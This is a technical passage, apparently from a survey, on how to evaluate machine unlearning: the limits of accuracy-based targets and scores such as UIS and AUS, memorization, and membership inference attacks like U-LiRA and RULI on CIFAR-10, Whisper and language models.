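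Retraining on CIFAR-10 scores 0.950, below DUCK's 0.986, even though the retrained model never saw the unlearn set. It scores lower because its test accuracy was 4.4 points below the original model's, a drop that probably comes mostly from differences in training. The lower score therefore reflects a weaker classifier, which has little to do with unlearning.

The CIFAR-10 row for L1-Sparse, a method that prunes the network before unlearning, contains an error. With the printed accuracies of 93.1% on the test set and 99.1% on the unlearn set, the formula gives 0.986, but the table gives 0.927. L1-Sparse still classifies almost the whole unlearn set correctly, yet either value is higher than the original model's 0.900 because L1-Sparse's higher test accuracy offsets this lack of forgetting.

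A fixed target prevents this exchange. The original ImageNet model is more than nine points above the target, so it fails regardless of its test accuracy. A ruined model can meet a one-sided target, but it ranks last on test accuracy.

### The gap that a good score can hide

In the ImageNet experiment, UIS ranks OrthoGrad first while AUS ranks GDR-GMA first, because the two metrics measure forgetting against different numbers. UIS compares accuracy on the unlearn set with the original model's test accuracy, and AUS compares it with the unlearned model's own test accuracy. OrthoGrad's accuracy on the unlearn set nearly matched the original model's test accuracy, but its own test accuracy had fallen, which left a gap of 2.4 points between the two sets. GDR-GMA overshot that target, but its gap was only 0.4 points.

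The disagreement is larger on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 retained photographs. OrthoGrad's model scored 81.2% on the unlearn set, close to the target of 82.0%, but only 73.4% on the test set. The gap between the two sets was 14.1 points before unlearning and still 7.8 afterwards. Accuracy fell by 14.9 points on the unlearn set and 8.6 on the test set, so more than half of the apparent forgetting was a general loss of performance.

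This result scores better than doing nothing on UIS (0.058 compared with 0.086) but worse on AUS (0.847 compared with 0.876). AUS counts the general loss twice, once as lost test accuracy and once in the remaining gap. UIS counts it only as lost test accuracy, because accuracy on the unlearn set is close to the fixed target UIS uses.

UIS also ranks DUCK (0.051) above OrthoGrad here, although DUCK missed the target by 4.5 points. A table with both accuracies and the remaining gap would show readers how each score arose. A model retrained without the unlearn set would show whether accuracy on that set should have ended nearer 82% or 73%.

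### How much can small differences mean?

A tolerance around the target makes test accuracy somewhat uncertain. With gradient ascent on the ImageNet ResNet-18, test accuracy fell by about 0.8 points for every point lost on the unlearn set. Two runs that stop half a point apart on the unlearn set could therefore differ by about 0.4 points on the test set for that reason alone. This matters for OrthoGrad's 0.6-point lead over GDR-GMA, but hardly for its five-point lead over gradient ascent.

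In larger ImageNet requests, OrthoGrad had a better UIS than GDR-GMA mostly because it stopped closer to the target. When Shamsian and colleagues removed 50,000 photographs, OrthoGrad scored 0.047 and GDR-GMA scored 0.056. Their test accuracies were nearly the same, at 63.5% and 63.3%, and about five sixths of the difference in UIS came from GDR-GMA overshooting the target.

Results also vary with the random choices in training and unlearning. Shamsian and colleagues average their random-unlearning results over three runs, but the original model's test accuracy is identical in all three, which indicates that they unlearned from a single trained model each time. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, show why that can mislead. They trained 75 models for each of several class-unlearning tasks and ran each unlearning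 method ten times on every model. If a researcher trains I models and runs unlearning J times on each, the variance of the average result is

(1/I) × (σ²<sub>train</sub> + σ²<sub>unlearn</sub>/J)

where σ²<sub>train</sub> is the variance between trained models and σ²<sub>unlearn</sub> is the variance between unlearning runs on the same model. More unlearning runs shrink only the second term in the brackets.

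For a method called UNSIR, the variance in unlearn-set accuracy averaged 38.6 squared percentage points between trained models and 22.9 between unlearning runs on the same model. The average of ten unlearning runs on one model therefore has a standard deviation of about 6.4 points, compared with about 2.5 for one run on each of ten models. Lanyon and colleagues calculate that a 95% confidence interval two points wide would take around 180 trained models, with three unlearning runs on each.

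After Lanyon and colleagues correct an error in its published code, SSD has no randomness of its own, so repeating it on the same model always gives the same result. But its accuracy on the unlearn set varied between trained models, with a standard deviation of about 21 points. A stopping rule should reduce this variation, because every run that reaches the target ends at a similar accuracy, though some of the variation may then show up in test accuracy instead.

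### Tuning and running time

A method's rank can also depend on how much it was tuned. Shamsian and colleagues tried 16 combinations of settings for OrthoGrad and 72 for SSD, but only three learning rates for SCAR, whose other settings they took from Bonato and colleagues. Because SCAR was tuned less, its win on CIFAR-10 is more impressive and its weak result on ImageNet is less conclusive. In Wang and colleagues' language-model comparison, older methods based on gradient ascent matched or beat several newer ones after careful tuning.

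The choice of score can also affect tuning. For random unlearning with ResNet-18, Shamsian and colleagues list the weakest settings they tried as the best for three methods: the least noise for FISHER, the smallest change for an influence-function method, and the lowest learning rate for gradient ascent combined with descent. On ImageNet, all three left both accuracies within 0.2 points of the original model's. A search guided by UIS would tend to favor such settings, because doing almost nothing gets a better score than unlearning with moderate damage.

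*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), on models that handle both images and text, uses another tuning rule, which selects the settings with the largest difference between average performance on the retain set and on the unlearn set. The rule uses only training data, so the test set stays out of the selection. For random unlearning, however, it would favour settings that push performance on the unlearn set far below its target.

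Neither test accuracy nor the combined scores include the cost of unlearning. These were the running times for random unlearning with the ViT:

| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| SSD | 10 minutes |
| SCRUB | 15 minutes |
| GDR-GMA | 18 minutes |
| Gradient ascent | 26 minutes |
| OrthoGrad | 44 minutes |
| DUCK | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| SCAR | 3 hours 17 minutes |
| FISHER | 12 hours 21 minutes |

SSD and SCRUB were fast but barely unlearned anything. OrthoGrad took more than twice as long as GDR-GMA but kept 2.8 points more test accuracy. It also needs more memory, because it computes a separate gradient for every retained example in a batch. LoRA cuts the computation in each step by about 40%.

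### Reporting the whole trade-off curve

Testing an unlearning method at a single stopping point gives one point on a curve. The curve runs from the original model, with full performance and nothing forgotten, to a model that has lost both the targeted knowledge and its general performance. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026) warn in *Forget What Comes Next* that the rule for choosing the stopping point can change which method looks best. They instead vary the strength of unlearning, plot forgetting against general performance, and rank language-model methods by the area under the resulting curve. They do this in eight settings, including personal information, hazardous knowledge and copyrighted text.

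Each curve requires many unlearning runs, and *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026) describes a way to limit the number. The procedure first tests one unlearning strength that hardly changes the model and one that badly damages it. It then adds measurements where the curve is steep, giving priority to the range of forgetting that matters in practice. To combine five independent runs, it estimates each curve's height at the same levels of forgetting and averages the results.

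The area under the curve is also a single number, but for random unlearning it includes levels of forgetting far from the target, so a method could gain a large area by doing well at levels nobody would choose. From the curve itself, a reader can look up each method's test accuracy when accuracy on the unlearn set is exactly 69.76%, and see whether the order would change if the right target were two points lower.

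## When is ordinary test data the wrong target?

A target that is off by two points can change the ranking of methods with similar scores. When the unlearn set is not a random sample, using the original model's test accuracy as the target can be wrong by 60 points or more, because the test set doesn't contain the same kind of examples as the unlearn set.

### A whole category

A classifier retrained without any photographs of a category never gives that label, so its accuracy on the unlearn set is 0%. Shamsian and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with the full retain set. Their original model classified 97.3% of the category's training photographs correctly and 82.0% of the whole test set. A developer who stopped unlearning at 82% would have a model that still recognised four in five of the unwanted photographs. Shamsian and colleagues therefore stopped class unlearning once accuracy on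 the category fell below 1%.

The test set needs changing too. A tenth of the CIFAR-10 test photographs show the removed category, and the retrained model gets all of them wrong. Its test accuracy was 74.2%, nearly eight points below the original model's, but it was about 82.5% on the other nine categories. With a target of zero, the retrained model's UIS would be 0.047, mostly because of the removed category.

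The penalty grows with the number of categories. When Shamsian and colleagues removed three of the ten, even a perfect classifier of the other seven could have scored no more than 70% on the full test set. They reported both versions:

| Method | Unlearn set | Test set, all ten categories | Test set, remaining seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDR-GMA | 0.5% | 56.9% | 81.2% |
| OrthoGrad | 0.0% | 59.1% | 84.4% |

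Seven tenths of 84.4% is 59.1%, so the whole difference between OrthoGrad's two test accuracies comes from the removed categories. Including those categories in the test data also shrinks OrthoGrad's lead over GDR-GMA from 3.2 percentage points to 2.2.

The right baseline for the 84.4% is the original model's accuracy on the same seven remaining categories. The original model's 82.0% covers all ten, and the remaining seven may be easier, so the higher figure doesn't show that unlearning improved the model. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues, 2026) lists a CIFAR-10 classifier's test accuracy for each category. The accuracy averages 89.9% over all ten, 93.0% without birds, cats and dogs, and 87.8% without automobiles, ships and horses.

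### Part of a category

If someone asks a developer to remove 200 cat photographs and the other cats stay in the training data, a retrained model can still recognise cats. The natural target is then its accuracy on unseen cats, which can be far from the overall average. These are some of the test accuracies from Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues:

| Category | Original model | Retrained model |
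|---|---|---|
| Cat | 78.3% | 67.4% |
| Dog | 84.1% | 77.9% |
| Airplane | 90.9% | 88.5% |
| Automobile | 96.2% | 93.6% |
| All ten | 89.9% | 85.9% |

The overall accuracy of 89.9% is 11.6 points above the original model's accuracy on unseen cats and 6.3 points below its accuracy on unseen automobiles. With 200 unlearn photographs and 1,000 test photographs of cats, the difference between the accuracies on the two sets has a standard deviation of only about three points, so a developer who used the overall figure as the target for cats would be off by much more than chance variation.

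For a request that mixes categories, the developer can weight each category by its share of the unlearn set:

target = Σ<sub>k</sub> (n<sub>k</sub>/n) × a<sub>k</sub>

where n<sub>k</sub> is the number of unlearn examples in category k, n is the total, and a<sub>k</sub> is the original model's test accuracy on that category. For 300 cats and 100 ships, with 94.9% accuracy on ships, the target is about 82%.

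This still assumes that retraining would leave each category's accuracy unchanged. When Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues retrained without a random eighth of the training data, accuracy fell by 10.9 points on cats but only 1.4 on trucks. Part of the drop may come from shorter training, since the retrained model was trained for 35 passes through the data and the original for 50. The retrained model's accuracy was similar on the two sets it was not trained on, at 86.3% on the unlearn set and 85.9% on the test set. If all the removed photographs had been of cats, the remaining training data would also have had fewer cats relative to dogs, and the retrained model would probably have misclassified more cats as dogs.

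### Typical and atypical examples

A developer can count cats. It is much harder to see whether a particular cat photograph is one that the model could have classified without training on it. Feldman's *memorization score* measures this. With A for the training procedure and D for the training data, as before, the score of example i is

mem(i) = P<sub>f∼A(D)</sub>(f(x<sub>i</sub>) = y<sub>i</sub>) − P<sub>f∼A(D∖i)</sub>(f(x<sub>i</sub>) = y<sub>i</sub>)

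The first term is the probability that a model trained on all the data predicts the example's label, and the second is that probability for a model trained without the example. If 98% of models get a photograph right after training on it and 30% get it right without training on it, its score is 0.68. Atypical and mislabelled examples tend to score high. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) adds that models usually learn atypical examples late in training, and that unlearning them may take more steps and do more damage to the rest of the model.

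Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, computed the score for every training photograph in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For each collection they formed three unlearn sets of 3,000 photographs, with the lowest scores, the scores nearest 0.5 and the highest scores, and retrained without each set:

| Memorization of the unlearn set | CIFAR-10, unlearn set | CIFAR-10, test set | CIFAR-100, unlearn set | CIFAR-100, test set |
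|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99.7% | 84.3% | 99.9% | 74.1% |
| Medium | 73.6% | 83.0% | 52.6% | 72.8% |
| High | 23.4% | 83.0% | 2.6% | 73.6% |

The original models' test accuracies were 84.4% and 75.0%, so retraining barely changed general performance. But the assumption that a retrained model does equally well on the unlearn set and the test set did not hold. On CIFAR-100, the usual target would be about 25 points too low for the least memorised photographs and 72 points too high for the most memorised.

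Errors of this size reverse the verdict on some methods. Gradient ascent on the highly memorised CIFAR-10 photographs scored 85.1%, within a point of the usual target, but the retrained model scored 23.4%. On the least memorised photographs, SalUn, which trains the model on random labels for the unlearn set, scored 81.3%. That would pass Shamsian and colleagues' one-sided rule, while the untouched original model, at 100%, would fail it even though it is the one that resembles the retrained model.

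Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues conclude that doing nothing can be acceptable for examples with low memorization scores, which they say are the vast majority. They also tried an unlearn set with 1,000 photographs from each of three levels of memorization. On CIFAR-10, they got the best result by leaving the low group alone, fine-tuning on retained data for the medium group and applying SalUn for the high group. Accuracy on the unlearn set was then 66.0%, compared with 64.2% for the retrained model and a usual target of 84.4%.

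A membership inference attack can have the same problem if it uses ordinary test data to represent unseen data. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues trained an attack to separate retained photographs from test photographs by the model's confidence. When they applied it to the retrained CIFAR-10 model, it classified 99% of the least memorised photographs chosen for unlearning as training data, although that model had never seen them.

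Memorization scores take too long for a developer to compute with each request. Timings in Zhao and Triantafillou's *Scalability of memorization-based machine unlearning* (2024) imply that computing the scores for CIFAR-10 took over 900 times as long as retraining once. Zhao and Triantafillou tested several faster estimates. One is the probability that the model gives to the right label, averaged over all training epochs. Its rank correlation with the memorization score was −0.80 on CIFAR-10 and −0.91 on CIFAR-100, where −1 would be a perfect reversed ranking, but the developer has to record it during the original training. For a finished model, the developer can instead fine-tune on held-out data and measure how much the model's predictions on each training example change. This estimate had a weaker correlation, at 0.67 on CIFAR-10 and 0.62 on CIFAR-100. A developer can use either estimate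 to spot unusual examples in a request, but not to predict what accuracy a retrained model would reach, because both only rank the examples.

The original model's internal representations can also indicate when test accuracy is the wrong target. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues ranked TinyImageNet photographs by how far their representations lay from the average one. A ResNet-18 retrained without the farthest 3,000 classified 92.2% of them correctly, but one retrained without a set much closer to the average classified only 37.8% of that set correctly. Test accuracy was about 64% in both cases.

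### Worst-case sets and near-duplicates

*Challenging Forgets* searches for the unlearn set on which unlearning has the least visible effect. It repeatedly unlearns the current selection, then shifts the selection towards examples on which the unlearned model's loss is still low. On CIFAR-10, models retrained without the resulting sets still classified essentially every photograph in them correctly, whether the set was 1% or 20% of the training data. For random sets of the same sizes, retrained models classified about 94% correctly.

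When the worst-case unlearn set was a tenth of the data, or 5,000 photographs, the retrained model's test accuracy was 94.7%. To lower accuracy on the unlearn set to that level, an unlearning method would have to introduce about 270 errors that the retrained model does not make. Fine-tuning on the retain set left unlearn accuracy at 100%, which matches retraining but misses the test-accuracy target. Boundary shrinking, which relabels the unlearn examples, lowered unlearn accuracy to 70.3%. That passes a rule requiring only that unlearn accuracy be no higher than test accuracy, but test accuracy also fell, to 72.1%.

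*Challenging Forgets* and Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues use "hard to unlearn" in nearly opposite senses. In *Challenging Forgets*, a set is hard if performance on it stays high after unlearning, so the search selects common examples that the rest of the data already covers. When the model predicted hair colour from celebrity photographs, many of the selected photographs showed blonde women, who were common in that collection. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues call a set hard if unlearning methods produce a model far from the retrained one, which usually happens with rare examples. A low score on a "worst-case" benchmark is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition the benchmark uses.

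*Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), which analyses an unlearning competition, found that some examples were hard to unlearn with every algorithm it considered. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) gives each example a difficulty score before unlearning, based on the parts of the network that the model uses to classify it. Researchers can use these scores to report results separately for easy and difficult examples, which a single worst-case set does not allow.

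Near-duplicates are an extreme case of easy examples, because a retrained model still has the other copy to learn from. Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues searched for the retained photograph most similar to each of their 5,000 unlearn photographs, comparing the original model's representations within the same category. One pair of ship photographs had a similarity of 0.998, out of a maximum of 1. They used the matches to measure damage to retained photographs, but a developer could use the same search to spot when the usual target is too low. Neither their experiments nor those in *Challenging Forgets* test duplicates separately, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The results for low memorization suggest that the right target could be close to 100%.

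Sometimes the test set contains none of the relevant unseen data. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) add a small white patch to some training photographs and give them all the same wrong label. A model trained on them learns to give that label to any photograph with the patch. Ordinary test photographs have no patch, so accuracy on them barely reflects whether the developer has removed the effect. They instead measure accuracy on unseen photographs with the patch, using the correct labels. Retraining failed this test when they manipulated 1% of the training data and removed only 80% of the manipulated examples, because the new model learned the same mistake from the rest.

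### A speaker who does not want to be transcribed

In the speech experiment, the proxy was misleading for a different reason. The table shows the percentage of words that the small Whisper model got wrong, averaged over five speakers. Shamsian and colleagues capped this figure at 100% because Whisper sometimes invents extra words, which can push the error rate above that.

| Model | Speaker's recordings in the unlearn set | New recordings of the speaker | Test set |
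|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.12% | 10.06% | 11.08% |
| Fine-tuned on retained data | 13.39% | 12.54% | 13.67% |
| GDR-GMA | 93.28% | 94.76% | 32.52% |
| SCRUB | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| OrthoGrad | 96.24% | 98.53% | 13.98% |

Before any unlearning, the error rates on the unlearn set and the test set differed by only 0.04 points, so the original model already met the proxy. The model also did slightly better on the same speakers' new recordings than on their old ones, so that comparison shows no advantage from training either. Shamsian and colleagues do not say whether Whisper's training audio included these recordings, and if it did not, there was no influence to remove.

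A speaker who has opted out would want OrthoGrad's model, because the original model still transcribes them just as well. But if UIS is calculated from the percentage of words that the model gets right, the original scores 0.0002, which is almost perfect, and OrthoGrad's scores 0.495.

For this purpose, Shamsian and colleagues replaced the proxy with their 75% stopping threshold. They still used test data to measure damage to other speakers. OrthoGrad raised the test error by 2.9 points and GDR-GMA raised it by 21.4, although both made the target speaker almost impossible to transcribe.

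This kind of unlearning suppresses an ability. A model that was never trained on the speaker would probably get about 11% of the speaker's words wrong, as it does with the people in the test set. A model that fails on one voice but transcribes others must carry some information in its parameters about what distinguishes that voice. OrthoGrad's model may therefore depend on the speaker's recordings more than the original did. That is acceptable to someone who wants to avoid being transcribed, but it does not satisfy a request to remove the recordings' influence.

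### The proxy can detect no more than the generalisation gap

The speech model shows a limit that also applies to random unlearning. The unseen-data proxy measures an advantage on the training data, so it can detect no more than the advantage the original model had.

The memorization score, averaged over a random set of training examples, equals the generalisation gap, apart from the tiny effect of training with one example fewer. This is because its first term averages to the expected accuracy on data the model trained on, and its second to the expected accuracy on data left out of training. A gap of 14.1 points, as in Shamsian and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, corresponds to an average score of about 0.14. If training on an example changes the model without making it more accurate on that example, the change does not add to the score, and the accuracy-based proxy cannot detect it.

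A small gap also takes more data to detect. If p is the accuracy on unseen data, G is the gap and the test set is very large, the gap reaches two standard deviations of sampling error when the unlearn set has about

n = 4p(1 − p)/G²

examples. At 82% accuracy and a gap of 14.1 points, that is 30 photographs. At 99% accuracy and a gap of one point, as with handwritten digits, it is about 400. Measuring the loss as well as the accuracy can help, because training often raises the probability of a label that the model would have chosen anyway.

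Language models can have a very small gap between their loss on ordinary training text and their loss on unseen text, because developers often train them on most of that ordinary text only once. During a single pass, the model predicts each passage before training on it, so the recorded losses are losses on unseen text. Any later advantage on a passage has to come from one update, which thousands of other updates may partly overwrite.

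Suppose a model predicts 50.0% of the tokens correctly in unseen text and 50.5% in text it has seen once. By the same formula, the difference would reach two standard deviations at about 40,000 tokens, or 200 passages of 200 tokens each. The real number would be higher, because tokens in the same passage are not independent. If one person asked for a single page to be removed, the proxy would almost never show whether the model had been trained on it.

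*Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based method* (2024) found that, for passages that appeared once in training, how strongly the model had memorised a passage correlated only weakly with how difficult it was to unlearn. The correlation became strong as passages were repeated. Jang and colleagues' passages started nearly 60 points above their threshold because they used passages that are easy to extract. A randomly chosen web page that appeared once in training would probably not start so far above it.

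### Can a matched validation set fix the target?

The obvious response to many of these failures is to choose better unseen data, as Kurmanji and colleagues do with the matched validation set for rewinding. This works well when the developer can observe what makes the unlearn set different. The developer can then test on unseen pictures of cats instead of the whole test set when the request is about cats, or on unseen photographs with a white patch instead of clean ones.

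In class unlearning, a matched test set still gives the wrong target if the target comes from the original model, because that model also recognises new photographs of the category. For goldfish, the target accuracy would be high when it should be zero. Rewinding can avoid this problem because it takes its target from the model after unlearning.

Atypical examples pose a harder problem. To find unseen photographs of equal difficulty, a developer would need to know how often a model that had never seen the unlearn photographs would classify them correctly, which is the number the target is supposed to estimate. The original model's confidence is a poor substitute, because training has raised it on the unlearn set but not on the validation set. Matching by similarity to retained examples is more promising and would also catch near-duplicates. But if that similarity is measured with the original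 model's representations, training on the unlearn set has affected it too.

For language models, even finding unseen text of the same kind can be difficult. The cleanest source is a random part of the collection that the developer set aside before training, like the Pile validation data that Jang and colleagues used. Because web text contains many quotations and copies, the developer would also have to remove held-out passages that reappear in the training data. Otherwise the model would have seen some of the held-out text, and the threshold would be too high.

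Someone who receives only a finished model may not know which text its developer held out. Text written after the training data was collected is unseen, apart from any old passages it quotes, but a model may predict it less well simply because it mentions new events and names. That would make older text look memorised by comparison. Text from another source differs in style and subject. The choice of unseen text can matter a great deal, as with the two very different thresholds for the same GPT-Neo model.

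Requests from a single author are even harder. Shamsian and colleagues could hold back some of each speaker's recordings, but if a novelist's complete works are in the training data, there may be no comparable text to set aside. Other novelists' books differ in style, and a new book by the same author might differ in subject or period.

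## Can performance match while the data's influence remains?

An original model that classifies 96% of 5,000 unlearn photographs correctly gets 4,800 of them right. To bring it down to a target of 82%, an unlearning method has to make it fail on 700 of those, and any 700 will do. Suppose a retrained model would recognise 4,100 of the photographs because they resemble others, and would miss 900 unusual ones. The original model has memorised 700 of the unusual ones. An unlearning method could leave all of these memorised and make the model fail on 700 typical photographs instead:

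| Photographs | Number | Retrained model | Unlearned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical, still recognised | 3,400 | right | right |
| Typical, now misclassified | 700 | right | wrong |
| Unusual, still memorised | 700 | wrong | right |
| Unusual, never memorised | 200 | wrong | wrong |

Both models score 82%, but they classify 1,400 photographs, or 28% of the set, differently. Let a<sub>i</sub> and b<sub>i</sub> be the probabilities that the unlearned and retrained models classify photograph i correctly. The two accuracies match whenever the differences a<sub>i</sub> − b<sub>i</sub> average to zero, even if individual differences are large. If the unlearned model also kept a test accuracy of 82%, it would get perfect UIS and AUS scores.

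An attacker who only checks whether the model gets a photograph right learns nothing on average, because the model is right on 82% of both unlearned and unseen photographs. An attacker who has trained similar models can learn more by comparing them with this one. If models that never saw a photograph always get it wrong and this model gets it right, it must have trained on that photograph. In the example, this attacker could decide 1,400 cases with certainty and would have to guess the other 3,600, for an accuracy of 0.28 × 100% + 0.72 × 50% = 64%.

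### One rule for all examples, or one for each

Hayes and colleagues divide membership inference attacks on unlearned models into two kinds. A *population attack*, such as the simple one Kurmanji and colleagues used to test SCRUB, applies the same rule to every example. A *per-example attack* uses a separate rule for each example, based on how models usually behave on that example.

Their per-example attack, U-LiRA, adapts an earlier attack called LiRA to unlearning. It works like this:

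1. Train many *shadow models*, which imitate the model under attack. Some train on the example and then unlearn it, and others never train on it.
2. Record the probability p that each shadow model gives to the example's right label, rescaled to φ = ln(p/(1 − p)). The rescaling spreads out values close to 0 and 1.
3. Fit one normal distribution to the values from models that unlearned the example, with mean μ<sub>1</sub> and variance σ<sub>1</sub>², and another to the values from models that never trained on it, with mean μ<sub>0</sub> and variance σ<sub>0</sub>².
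4. Calculate the same value, o, for the model under attack and compare how likely it is under the two distributions.

The comparison is a likelihood ratio:

R = N(o; μ<sub>1</sub>, σ<sub>1</sub>²) / N(o; μ<sub>0</sub>, σ<sub>0</sub>²)

where N is the height of the normal curve at o. If the two cases are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the model unlearned the example is R/(1 + R). Perfect unlearning would make the two distributions identical, so this probability would be 50% for every example.

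Suppose that φ averages 3 in models that unlearned an unusual photograph and 0 in models that never trained on it, both with a standard deviation of 1. The model under attack gives the right label a probability of 0.92, so o is 2.44. The ratio is about 17, and the attacker can be 94% sure that the model unlearned the photograph. For a typical photograph, the averages might be 2 after unlearning and 4 without training, because the method lowered the model's confidence too far. The same 0.92 then gives a ratio of about 3 and a 75% probability that the model unlearned the photograph. The model is too confident about the unusual photograph and not confident enough about the typical one, but a population attack can't distinguish them because the right label has a probability of 0.92 in both cases.

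U-LiRA assumes an attacker who knows the training and unlearning procedures and has access to similar data. Hayes and colleagues accept that this may be unrealistic in most settings, but argue that an evaluation should come as close as possible to the best attack.

### 10,240 unlearned models

To test the attacks, they trained 256 ResNet-18 classifiers, each on a random half of the CIFAR-10 training photographs, so about 128 models had trained on any given photograph. They made each model separately unlearn 40 random selections of 200 photographs from one category, which produced 10,240 unlearned models for each method. Half of these were shadow models and half were targets for the attacks. For every photograph in the category, U-LiRA used 128 shadow models that had unlearned it and 128 that had never trained on it.

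Hayes and colleagues discarded runs that failed an unlearning method's own success criteria. For SCRUB, accuracy on the unlearn set had to be similar to accuracy on unseen examples of the same kind and lower than accuracy on the retain set, which had to stay high. The remaining SCRUB models had therefore all passed a version of the unseen-data proxy that uses a matched validation set.

Without unlearning, both attacks were right more than 78% of the time. The simple attack's accuracy fell below 55% for the two best methods, SCRUB and L1-Sparse, which suggests that little information remained. But U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large. If the simple attack was right just under 55% of the time, U-LiRA would have been right roughly 60% to 65% of the time. U-LiRA beat the simple attack on every method, even though the simple attack could learn its rule from the target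 model's own outputs and U-LiRA had to rely on other models.

The two attacks ranked the unlearning methods in a similar order, so a researcher may be able to choose between methods using the attack that needs less compute, even though it understates how much information each method leaves behind.

Each model trained on half the usual data and without random changes to the photographs, which kept average test accuracy to only 73% and favours memorisation. These models therefore probably memorised more than well-trained ones would, and the leak may not be as large in stronger classifiers.

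### Different examples need different amounts of unlearning

The average attack accuracy hides large differences between photographs. Hayes and colleagues compared U-LiRA's membership probability for each photograph before and after unlearning, averaged over 100 target models. Most methods lowered the probability for a large share of the photographs, but every method raised it for some. Someone who asked for a photograph to be removed could therefore become easier to identify.

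Chance can also affect the test result. Researchers trained 100 target models that differed only in the order of the training batches, then unlearned the same photograph from each. U-LiRA's average membership probability for the photograph was above 90%, but for ten of the models it wrongly classified the photograph as never trained on. A developer who tested only one of those ten would have concluded that unlearning had worked.

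Unlearning also reduced privacy for people who had not asked for their data to be removed. SCRUB and L1-Sparse each made more than half of the retained examples easier to identify as training data. The worst method was NegGrad+, which combines gradient ascent on the unlearn set with gradient descent on the retain set. It made nearly 70% of the retained examples easier to identify. This is probably because these methods train on the retain set again, which increases overfitting. Hayes and colleagues suggest using differential privacy when training on the retain set. The unseen-data proxy would not reveal the problem, because it compares only the unlearn set with unseen data.

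In a language-model experiment, U-LiRA's accuracy depended heavily on when unlearning stopped. Researchers fine-tuned PaLM 2, a Google model, on 1,000 ordinary prompts with answers and 300 invented examples, consisting of 100 random strings, 100 pieces of made-up private information and 100 false answers. The model memorised all 300, and the researchers then used each group as the unlearn set in a separate experiment. With the random strings, U-LiRA was least accurate after two passes of unlearning, but by the tenth pass it was as accurate as before unlearning began. The strings' losses had gone from unusually low to unusually high. With the private information, U-LiRA's accuracy fell slowly and was still near 80% after ten passes.

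These language-model figures may overstate how much of each example remained. The comparison models had never trained on the 300 examples, but they also had not gone through unlearning. U-LiRA could therefore have distinguished the models partly by general changes that unlearning caused. The CIFAR-10 experiment did not have this problem because its comparison models had unlearned other photographs.

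Because examples can unlearn at different rates, Hayes and colleagues tried stopping separately for each of the random strings. They left a string out of further unlearning steps once its log-probability had fallen to the average for models that had never trained on it, and ended the run when more than half the strings had been left out. Many strings kept becoming less probable even after being left out, probably because the model was learning to give any random string a high loss. The method was an improvement, but U-LiRA was still right more than 75% of the time. The experiment showed that examples in one model cannot simply be unlearned independently.

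Even U-LiRA can miss a difference. It uses normal curves, which fit badly if, for example, half the unlearned models are far too confident about a photograph and half are not confident enough. In an artificial case like this, U-LiRA scored about 58%, while a version with more flexible curves scored nearly 80%. For one real CIFAR-10 photograph, they scored 50.1% and 55.6%, respectively.

### DUCK's result points the other way

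Cotogni and colleagues also tested DUCK with a per-example attack and found almost no sign of the unlearn set. They removed random CIFAR-10 photographs and scored the attack by how often it ranked a random unlearned photograph above a random unseen one, a measure called the AUC, where 0.5 means guessing. They also measured how many unlearned photographs the attack identified when it wrongly flagged only 1% of the unseen ones. The results are averages over five runs:

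| Model | AUC | Identified at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.617 | 7.1% |
| Retrained | 0.502 | 1.0% |
| DUCK | 0.506 | 1.0% |

DUCK's AUC is 0.004 above the retrained model's, about the same as the standard deviation between runs. DUCK also nearly met the accuracy target in random unlearning on CIFAR-10, so here the proxy and the attack give consistent results.

However, they had not adapted the attack to unlearning. It was the "offline" version of LiRA, which compares the model only with shadow models that never trained on the photograph. None of the shadow models had unlearned anything. The attack's score is the probability that such a model would be less confident in the right label than the model under attack:

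score = Φ((o − μ<sub>0</sub>)/σ<sub>0</sub>)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Only unusually high confidence produces a high score. In the earlier example of a typical photograph, where o was 2.44 and μ<sub>0</sub> was 4, the score would be 0.06. This attack would treat the photograph as almost certainly unseen, while U-LiRA gave a 75% chance that the model had unlearned it. If DUCK leaves some photographs with too much confidence and others with too little, the two errors can also offset each other in the AUC.

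The result is still good evidence against the situation in the opening example, where the model keeps hundreds of unusual photographs memorised. If it did, the model would be unusually confident about those photographs, and the attack should flag more than 1% of the unlearn set. The result doesn't show whether DUCK leaves a trace by making the model too unsure of the photographs, which is plausible because the method pulls each one towards a wrong category.

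The attack was also weak against the original model. That model had a generalisation gap of 11 points, so an attacker who knew only whether each answer was right would reach an AUC of about 0.555. Information about confidence raised this by only 0.06. The attack would be a much stronger test if its shadow models had also gone through DUCK.

### Revised attacks and harder examples

A later attack, RULI, separates the influence of one example from the general effects of unlearning. In *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) compare models that unlearned an example with models that never trained on it but unlearned other data. Both groups have undergone unlearning, so any difference should come from the example itself. They also use flexible curves instead of normal (Gaussian) ones. A separate RULI test compares the unlearned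 model's outputs with those of retrained models.

They also argue that testing on random examples makes unlearning look safer than it is, because models memorise most examples only slightly. They first ran LiRA on ordinary trained models to find the vulnerable examples. The table shows RULI's results on CIFAR-10 for SCRUB and for GA+, which runs gradient ascent and then fine-tunes on retained data. The accuracy gap is the difference in accuracy on the unlearn set between the unlearned and retrained models.

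| Method | Unlearn set | Accuracy gap | AUC | Identified at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCRUB | Random | 0.5 points | 52% | 3% |
| SCRUB | Random, one category | 0.3 points | 61% | 1% |
| SCRUB | Mixed, attack on vulnerable half | 7.5 points | 73.5% | 8.5% |
| GA+ | Mixed, attack on vulnerable half | 7.75 points | 76.2% | 22.8% |

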